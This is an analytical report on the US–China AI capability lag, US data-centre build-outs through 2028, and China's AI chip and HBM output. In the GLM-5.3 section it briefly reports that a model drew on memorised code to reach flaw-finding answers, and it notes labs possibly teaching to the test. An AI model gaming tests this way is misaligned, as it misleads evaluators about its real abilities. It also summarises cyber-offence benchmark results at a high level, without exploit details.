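| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
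| SMT 2025 | Maths | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Maths | 91.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

DeepSeek more than doubled its software score between R1 in January and V3.1 in August. Much of that gain probably came from learning to work as an agent, carrying out tasks step by step with software tools, which R1 could barely do. Progress after August was slower. CAISI called K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1, and it did no better than V3.1 on Cybench.

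### Four, six or eight months in the first half of 2026

Kimi K2.5 ended the plateau in January 2026 and passed o3 on the ECI. On 20 April Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, and both passed GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released the same month, was also eight months behind. The two estimates cover different models and partly different tests, so their agreement makes the eight-month figure more credible.

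Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 much lower, at four months. It compares open-weight models with closed ones, but the top open-weight models in its table over that period were Chinese, from Moonshot and Z.ai, so the result is close to a US–China comparison.

The four-month lag seems inconsistent with the 8-point average gap that Epoch AI also reports. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months at that rate. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI uses to illustrate an 8-point gap, came out more than eight months apart. The four months may be counted from the next higher-scoring model, as in the five-month reading of K2.6. Whatever the cause, the average lag in early 2026, as defined here, was probably longer than four months.

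Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and claimed that its coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both of which were at most two months old. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, but rated its overall capability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than the 44% DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored two months earlier. GPT-5.5 scored 78% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

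The difference between Chinese companies' claims and outside tests has been fairly consistent. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro two months behind, while CAISI found it was eight months behind. Z.ai's claim implied that GLM-5.2 was at most two months behind, while CAISI found six. American companies also present their models favorably, but a lag calculated from Chinese launch announcements will be several months too short.

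Part of this difference seems to come from whether the test questions are public. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Ihle thinks Chinese labs are teaching to the test, possibly without meaning to. His analysis predates GLM-5.2. The article puts that model about four months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, whose questions were mostly public at the time.

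*GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 50 on that index in February, one point behind the two-month-old GPT-5.2 and three behind Claude Opus 4.6. On the ECI, GLM-5 scored 146.6, the same as the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores put Z.ai about two months behind on the first index and eight on the ECI.

scaling01 blames the composition of the Artificial Analysis index. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of its weight, and it took no account of how hard each test was. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* adds a commercial reason. High scores on this index directly affect Z.ai's share price, and many labs, American ones included, buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. Interconnects doesn't think Z.ai has done this to a degree that damages its models.

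### How close did Kimi K3 come?

Kimi K3 briefly looked like a second DeepSeek moment. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, and within hours it topped Arena's coding leaderboard. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that no Chinese model had done this before. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, the week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model, on 12.

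scaling01 points out what Moonshot left out. The 35 benchmarks included 24 for vision and agent tasks, and none for hacking, long documents or serious mathematics. Epoch AI's early results had K3 still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. scaling01's provisional ECI score for K3 is 155.5, with a range of 153.9 to 158.2. That makes K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind, depending on which neighbouring US model one counts from. On the Artificial Analysis index the same calculation gives 1.2 to 1.6 months.

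That month, the British and American institutes jointly ran two tests of K3's hacking ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most concrete evidence on what K3 could do.

One was ExploitBench, which consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and has to turn the flaw into a working attack, with credit for each stage it completes. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In CAISI's own run a few weeks earlier, GLM-5.2 had scored 21%, Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%. Mythos Preview is a powerful hacking model that Anthropic has offered only to vetted organisations since April. If the two runs are roughly comparable, K3 was not far behind Opus 4.8.

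Most of K3's points came from the early stages, though. On none of the 41 flaws did it reach the last stage, arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target machine. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws. The 32% score therefore overstates how useful K3 would have been to an attacker who needs a finished exploit.

The other test, called The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 sequential steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best two publicly released closed models had completed it in six and seven.

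The result is best treated as provisional, partly because Moonshot hosted the model in a way that limited which tests the institutes could run. K3's overall hacking rating therefore rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes also tested the American models with their outer safeguards off. The public versions of those models refuse much of this work, while K3's safeguards did not block any of it. The test therefore measures what each lab can build, and the gap between what ordinary customers can get from American and Chinese models is smaller.

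### Conflicting evidence on GLM-5.3

A month later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and four organisations, including Z.ai itself, produced quite different impressions of its hacking ability.

CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports Z.ai's own figures, unverified at the time, comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5. The two were level at finding flaws, with GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5% on the CyberGym test and Mythos 5 scoring 83.8%. Z.ai admitted that its model was well behind at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54% on ExploitBench against 78% for Mythos 5. Given six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

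Anthropic ran its own tests and was more alarmed. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete ExploitBench attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so the lag would be four months on one of the hardest tasks these models do. The result calls for caution because Anthropic was arguing that open-weight models like this one are dangerous, but Anthropic has little commercial interest in saying that a free model nearly equals its own.

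The security company Irregular found a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. In a separate flaw-finding test, memorised code contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so this doesn't bias the comparison in an obvious direction, but it makes any flaw-finding score on open-source code less meaningful.

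Epoch AI's estimate falls between Anthropic's result and Irregular's. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's hacking index, and first among open-weight models. That far before the August announcement was January or February 2026, about when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

Barry's estimate of six to seven months has since circulated as a general estimate of how far China is behind, though it doesn't cover mathematics, writing or ordinary coding. Ahmed's article of 27 November 2026 uses it that way, under a headline that Chinese models are falling behind by up to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 at 60 points. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports scores of 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same index. Since K3 had passed Opus 4.8, GLM-5.3 was at most about two and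 a half months behind on that index.

### Does the lag have a trend?

The gap between the best American and Chinese ECI scores was about 3 points when R1 came out in January 2025. It was nearly 9 points in early December 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max), nearly 8 in late April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6), and about 5 by July (Fable 5 and Kimi K3). These scores come from different editions of the index and K3's is provisional, so each figure could be off by a couple of points. Even so, the gap seems to have widened during 2025 and narrowed in the first half of 2026, and the lags in the table show much the same pattern.

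Government tests also show the gap narrowing in 2026. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind and GLM-5.2 six. UK AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind in hacking, while V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind. Both comparisons rest on very few models, and UK AISI had run the 2025 tests internally without publishing them.

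It's risky to extrapolate from this because the American models that GLM-5.2 matched all date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI has seen since it began testing in 2023. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

scaling01 tried to estimate the forward-looking lag for Mythos Preview, which has an estimated ECI of 161. A line through the best Chinese models reaches that level in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The uncertainty band runs from about nine months to fourteen, so it includes the one-year mark that defines a wide gap. If one uses only Moonshot's or only Z.ai's models, which have improved faster than that line, the central estimate is a little under nine months. All of this assumes that Chinese labs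 keep improving at the same rate.

Over the longer run, the two countries' ECI scores have risen at similar speeds. scaling01 estimates gains of 14 points a year each for Moonshot and OpenAI, 16 for Z.ai, and 18 for Anthropic, or 25 including Mythos Preview. The fitted national lines are about six months apart and don't cross in the future, but scaling01's lines on the Artificial Analysis index cross in late 2027, with China ahead. That seems a weak basis for a forecast because Artificial Analysis has since replaced most of the index's tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 18 points on the new version in November.

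So the lag shows no steady trend. Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023 is still a reasonable guess for general capability in late 2026. Going by the autumn figures, the lag may have grown since July, but Barry's estimate covers only hacking and the 18-point gap has no earlier figures to compare it with. No Chinese model released after August, including K3.1 Pro, has a dated match in these series, so they might not yet show a widening that began in the autumn.

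### Where the lag is smallest and largest

Chinese models have almost no lag on exam questions. In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, the same as Opus 4.8. On three school mathematics competitions, it was within two points of GPT-5.5. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. But scores on these tests are close to the maximum. On FrontierMath, where models still have room to improve, K3 lagged by at least seven months.

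Chinese models have both their smallest lags and some of their largest in coding. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June GLM-5.2 ranked second to Fable 5 on Arena's web development leaderboard, where people vote on which model builds the better web page. It was 61 points behind, which means it should win about 41% of votes between the two. K3 took first place the next month. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects, so some of this strength carries over to harder work.

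GLM-5.2 lags further behind on longer programming jobs. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that it scored 81 to Opus 4.8's 85 on command-line terminal tasks, but 13 to 26 on long-duration coding. PortBench, which uses private questions and large jobs, shows a similar drop. Opus 4.6, from February, scored 60% there, so GLM-5.2's 42% in June puts it more than four months behind on that kind of work, and possibly much more.

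Hacking was one of DeepSeek's two weakest fields in 2025, but the lag in months has been shorter than one might expect from the scores. By June 2026, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with a four-month-old American model in hacking and a six-month-old one overall. The gap in scores was still large, at 39% for GLM-5.2 against 71% for GPT-5.5 on CAISI's set of hacking challenges, because American models had improved so much that spring.

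In UK AISI's tests, two Chinese models lagged further behind American ones on a long hacking task than on short ones. Each model got five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. On the long task, The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 but finished about level with Opus 4.5, so its lag grew from four months to seven. V4 Pro's lag grew from five months to more than seven, because it did worse on the long task than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been the best American model even when it came out.

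In *Import AI 465*, Clark reads this as a sign that open-weight models can look strong while lacking some ability to generalise. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he stands to benefit from that conclusion, but the results from PortBench and the long coding tasks fit it. UK AISI is more cautious. It has only a few simulated networks to test on, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

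## How large will US training clusters be through 2028?

At the end of November 2026, the largest American AI site had about 1.2 gigawatts of computing hardware. If the projects now under construction finish on schedule, the largest in 2028 will have about 2.3 gigawatts. Its chips will also be newer, so it should have about three times the compute of today's largest site. Most of these projects have run some months late so far. Companies also often split a site among several jobs, so the clusters that train models will usually be smaller than the sites.

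### The largest sites

The power figures below cover only the computing hardware. Epoch AI estimated the current figures for the five biggest sites at the end of November. The rest come from its pages on individual sites and its change log, which it updated between June and November.

| Site | Users | MW now | H100-equivalents now | MW planned | H100-equivalents planned | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
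| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1.48m | 1,531 | 1.82m | Q1 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | Anthropic | 1,037 | 0.82m | 1,925 | 1.75m | Q1 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | OpenAI | 824 | 1.02m | 824 | 1.02m | Complete |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 0.77m | 1,022 | 1.16m | Q3 2028 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | Probably OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 0.77m | – | – | – |
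| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Probably OpenAI, Microsoft | 369 | 0.45m | 2,263 | 4.53m | Q2 2028 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Anthropic | 340 | 0.28m | – | – | – |
| Madison, Mississippi (Amazon) | Possibly Anthropic | 284 | 0.21m | 683 | 0.51m | Q1 2028 |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Probably Anthropic | 210 | 0.29m | 378 | 0.53m | Q1 2027 |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle) | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 1,750 | 5.10m | Q4 2028 |
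| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 | 0 | 1,632 | 4.14m | Q1 2028 |

The site with the most power in 2028 may not have the most compute. Fairwater Wisconsin should have about 500 megawatts more than the New Mexico site, but Epoch AI assumes New Mexico will use more efficient chips and so estimates that it will have more H100-equivalents.

Anthropic and OpenAI both spread their work over several sites. An agreement in May 2026 gave Anthropic the use of all of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Anthropic probably also uses Lake Mariner, a former coal plant that now houses Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Together with New Carlisle, these sites provide about 1.6 gigawatts, not counting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 or Amazon's Madison site. OpenAI would have about 1.8 gigawatts if it had all of Abilene and both Fairwater sites, but Microsoft probably uses some of Fairwater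 itself. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* describes a further deal that would give Anthropic over a gigawatt of Google's chips during 2026, spread across Google's data centres.

According to Epoch AI, compute at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and power every ten months. The projects in the table would not sustain that pace of compute growth. At that pace, starting from Colossus 2's present size, the largest site would have about 8 million H100-equivalents in May 2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin is due to have 4.5 million.

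That comparison may be a bit unfair, because Epoch AI lists only projects that have begun construction. Colossus 2 reached 946 megawatts about sixteen months after land clearing began, so a project that begins in early 2027 could still be among the largest sites by late 2028. Even without such a project, Chinese sites are far smaller than the largest US ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

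### From a gigawatt to a training run

Abilene is useful for estimating how much computing a gigawatt can support because its buildings are nearly identical. Each has 103 megawatts for computing and about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). That is 2.06 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100s.

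A one-gigawatt site would then have:

1,000,000 kW ÷ 2.06 kW ≈ 485,000 Blackwell chips

485,000 × 2.5 ≈ 1.2 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI counts an H100 as performing 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so at full speed for three months the site would perform:

1.2 million × 1.979 × 10^15 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP

Real runs get less than that out of their chips, which spend time waiting for data and for each other and sometimes break. Assuming the run averages a third of peak speed, the total is about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, 12 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest run of 2025. Developers who train with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast, would get about 3 × 10^27. A gigawatt of Blackwell chips therefore allows a run perhaps 6 to 12 times as large as the largest of 2025, if one run gets the whole site for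 three months.

Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, does much more work per watt. Epoch AI projects that sites opening in 2028 will have 2.4 to 2.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of new capacity, at least double the Blackwell rate. On the same assumptions, the New Mexico site could do about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP in three months, roughly 50 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

These projections depend heavily on which chips arrive. On 30 October, Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million, because it had replaced about 130,000 of the expected Rubin chips in its estimate with 200,000 Blackwell chips (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). The site would have more chips but nearly 40% less compute.

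Sharing a cluster also reduces the size of each training run. Colossus 2, for example, has at least three users. A run using half of a one-gigawatt site would be three to six times the size of Grok 4's.

### Joining chips and joining sites

When a model trains on hundreds of thousands of chips, each chip works on part of the calculation and constantly needs results from the others, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle. In Microsoft's Fairwater design, according to Converge Digest, each rack joins 72 Blackwell chips with links of 1.8 terabytes a second. Between racks, the rate is 18 times slower, at 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) a second.

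Adding more fibre between sites does not reduce the delay caused by distance. The two Fairwater sites are about 1,100 kilometres apart, so a signal takes more than five milliseconds each way. Developers therefore keep the parts of the calculation that communicate most inside one rack. Distant sites can work on different batches of text and combine the resulting model updates less often.

Microsoft is building for this kind of training. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes dedicated fibre cables that connect its AI sites, and Converge Digest reports that Microsoft laid more than 120,000 miles of new fibre in a year. The two Fairwater sites together have about a gigawatt today and should have nearly 1.4 gigawatts in February 2027, when Epoch AI expects a second Wisconsin building to open. Amazon took a similar approach with the cluster it built for Anthropic. In *AWS’ mega multistate AI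 data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, Albergotti (2025) described that cluster as one million Amazon chips spread over three states.

If a single training run can span sites like these without losing too much efficiency, the largest site no longer limits the size of the largest run, and a two-gigawatt cluster could exist before any two-gigawatt site does. It is unclear how much efficiency would be lost at this scale.

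### From first power to a released model

Workers began clearing land for Abilene's first two buildings in May 2024, and the first was running sixteen months later, in late September 2025. Oracle began delivering racks of chips in June 2025, so filling and starting that building took about three months. Epoch AI estimates that the last of the eight buildings came online in November 2026.

Training and testing take further months. Colossus 1 reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, and xAI released Grok 4, which it trained there, in July. This is only one case, but five months is about what one would expect for a three-month run followed by further training and safety tests. A pause in training would lengthen the delay.

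Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts by mid-June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), so a model trained on most of it could appear around the start of 2027. New Carlisle and Abilene reached their current size only in October and November, so a model trained on all of either site is unlikely before spring 2027.

With the same five months added, models from Fairwater Wisconsin at full size would arrive in late 2028, and models from the New Mexico site around the middle of 2029. Most American models people use during 2028 will therefore come from clusters of one to two gigawatts.

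### Announced and built

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. 3DTested reported at the time that satellite images showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the site was at 239 megawatts in January and 490 in April. At the end of November it was still well short of 1.5 gigawatts.

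Musk's later numbers also look high. Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, an article for investors, quotes a post of 25 September in which Musk said Colossus 2 had 550,000 Blackwell chips and would get 440,000 more by the end of November. At Abilene's power use per chip, the full 990,000 would need about two gigawatts. Epoch AI's figures for the end of November imply about 580,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimates for Memphis are close to SpaceX's official figure. The company's quarterly report, as Heffernan relays it, listed 1.4 gigawatts of computing hardware at the end of June, and Epoch AI's figures for the two Memphis sites at about that date add up to 1.3.

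Meta announced in July 2025 that Prometheus would be a one-gigawatt cluster in 2026, according to Economy Middle East. The site had about two-thirds of a gigawatt at the end of November, and Epoch AI doesn't expect a full gigawatt of computing hardware there until the third quarter of 2028. Hyperion, by contrast, would be ahead of Meta's stated schedule of two gigawatts by 2030 if its first phase of 1.6 gigawatts is ready in early 2028. Meta has said that Hyperion will eventually reach five gigawatts, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) finds no concrete evidence yet that the Louisiana site alone will reach that size.

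Microsoft nearly met its start date for Fairwater Wisconsin. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center* gave the date as early 2026, and the first building started in April. The full site has slipped more. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, while its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now projects 2.3 gigawatts by May 2028. Part of that drop may be a change in what the figure covers, since 2.3 gigawatts of computing would need around three with cooling included, but that would not explain the delay of about half a year.

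Independent forecasters have also been too optimistic. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt between January and July 2026. By the end of November 2026 only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had a gigawatt of computing hardware, though Abilene also reaches a gigawatt if its cooling and other overheads are counted. Delays of a few months to half a year have been common, so the 2028 dates in the table may be too early.

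### Spending and finance

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made capital investments of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), which gave a projection of $600 to $700 billion for 2026. The Financial Times put their planned spending at about $725 billion. Microsoft's share is about $190 billion, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). These totals include much more than AI chips, but they leave out Oracle and SpaceXAI, which own three of the operating sites in the table.

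Epoch AI's estimates imply a cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt. Finishing Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle, Hyperion and the New Mexico site would cost about $230 billion, excluding capacity that was already running, with most of the spending in 2027 and 2028.

In June Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, they will have to draw on savings, borrow or bring in other investors. Meta has already raised outside money for Hyperion through a $27 billion deal that keeps the debt off its balance sheet, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana*.

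Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in August, after studying Anthropic's plans, that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for sites already under construction. Later sites face more risk because many builders depend on long leases to a few AI companies. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to 2029, according to Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects. If AI revenue fell, projects not yet under construction would be the easiest to cancel.

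### Power, memory and local approval

Power has already delayed at least one major site. At Prometheus, Meta housed chips in large tents because they are quicker to build than ordinary data centres, and planned gas plants next door to power them. In August 2026 some of the tents were finished but idle because the gas plants were not ready. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) projects that the last six tents will start only in mid-2028, when another gas plant is due. Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the site's start date then depends on how quickly the plant is built.

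Other developers have done the same. SpaceXAI powers Colossus 2 with gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval came faster there. The New Mexico site is to run on up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026). For Hyperion, Meta and the utility Entergy plan ten gas plants totaling 7.5 gigawatts, which would add more than 30% to Louisiana's grid capacity, according to Fortune (2026). That is far more power than the first phase needs, so Meta may be serious about expanding the site after 2028.

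Memory is a less visible limit. AI chips need HBM, a fast stacked memory that only a few companies make in quantity. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips has about 14 terabytes of it, so a one-gigawatt site needs roughly 94,000 terabytes. A shortage could leave finished buildings with fewer or older chips than planned, even if construction continued. Estimates based on satellite images of cooling equipment would be slow to reflect this.

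Local opposition is also growing. A March 2026 Gallup poll, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), found that 71% of American adults oppose building AI data centres in their area. Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of the Stargate sites, has banned future data centres. Texas has more of the large sites tracked by Epoch AI than any other state. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants data centres to pay for their own power, according to BIC Magazine's *Giga Energy approves $1B lease on a 60MW Texas AI data center*. Her proposal would raise costs but would not necessarily stop projects.

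New bans and conditions mostly affect sites that have not started, so they threaten growth after 2028 more than the sites in the table. The largest current dispute is over Colossus 3, a site of up to six gigawatts that SpaceX wants to build in Cochise County, Arizona. It would be several times the size of Colossus 2. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that SpaceX cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades and that gas turbines may supply the site at first. Arizona's attorney general has asked the county to postpone its 9 December vote on the project.

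## How many AI chips can China make for itself by 2028?

Chinese companies will probably make AI chips equivalent to 1.5 to 3 million H100s in 2028, up from about 0.6 million in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone could ship nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. The New Mexico site that Oracle is building for OpenAI should hold about 5 million by the end of 2028, more than all of China's chipmakers are likely to produce that year.

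Memory is the main limit on China's AI chip output. China can design AI chips and can probably make enough of the logic dies that do the computing, but it makes very little HBM, the fast stacked memory that sits beside them.

### The designers

Huawei, the telecoms equipment company, designs the Ascend chips that provide most of China's AI computing power. It shipped 812,000 AI chips in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, was second among Chinese designers with 265,000. The chip specialist Cambricon and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, shipped about 116,000 each.

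Huawei's lead over other Chinese chip designers is larger in compute than in chip counts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese designers had supplied AI chips worth about 904,000 H100-equivalents by early 2026, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounted for more than three quarters of that total. By ChinaTalk's figures, the average T-Head chip is worth 0.15 of an H100 and the average Cambricon chip 0.26. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main chip of 2025, is worth about 0.8 on paper.

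Smaller designers have ambitious targets, but they compete with Huawei for the same factories and memory. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that Cambricon hoped to more than triple its output. The research firm IDC put Cambricon's share at 5% of a market of about 2 million chips in the first half of 2026, or roughly 100,000 chips. Cambricon would have to ship four times as many in the second half to reach its target.

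### Making logic with older machines

TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. US rules bar Huawei from using TSMC, so it relies on SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. SMIC can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so it uses older machines that need several passes to print one fine layer. The extra passes slow production, raise costs and create more chances for error.

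SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past a 5-nanometre-class process before 2030.

Defects also make large dies expensive. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without one is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those chips work, D is about 0.0026, and only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

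Yield probably explains why the Ascend 950, Huawei's new chip for 2026, is slower than the 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the larger dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the slower chip as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling. Both explanations can be true, because many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, which made nearly three million of them for Huawei before the scheme came to light.

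Estimates of China's capacity to make advanced chips differ widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI sau 4 năm* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of 8,000 in 2025, 20,000 in 2027 and 42,000 in 2028. The Morgan Stanley estimate is much lower even though it covers the whole country and includes less advanced processes, up to 12 nanometres.

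Even the low estimate may be enough for AI chips. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of the Ascend 950's size. If 35% of them work, one wafer supplies about 25 chips, so 1.5 million chips a year would need only 5,000 wafers a month. Phone chips and other designers' AI chips need the same production lines, and SMIC's actual yield could be lower than 35%. Still, the calculation makes it quite plausible that logic is no longer the main bottleneck, as SemiAnalysis argues.

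### Why HBM is hard

AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory dies and running thousands of vertical wires through the stack, so that more data can move at once. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) divides making HBM into producing the memory dies, producing a base die that routes the signals, and packaging them together.

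CXMT, China's largest memory maker, makes ordinary memory well but struggles to stack it. *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the Korean newspaper Chosun, says that 25 to 30% of its eight-layer HBM3 stacks come off the line usable and about 70% of those pass the final tests, which implies an overall yield of 18 to 21%. The roughly 3,000 vertical connections in each stack cause much of the trouble.

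Yields are low because one bad layer ruins a whole stack. If every layer is equally likely to be good and nothing else goes wrong, CXMT's 27% yield on eight-layer stacks implies that each layer succeeds about 85% of the time. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, gets about 70%, or nearly 96% per layer. CXMT could therefore more than double its output of good stacks with a fairly modest improvement per layer. At 85% per layer, though, twelve-layer stacks would yield only 14%, so the taller stacks that newer chips use are even harder for CXMT to make.

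The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report, says CXMT still plans limited production of the next generation, HBM3E, despite yields of 20 to 30%. In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Chinese chip designers want it because they can't get enough of anything better, and unofficial imports can cost several times the normal price. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers have raised their chip prices by 20 to 50%.

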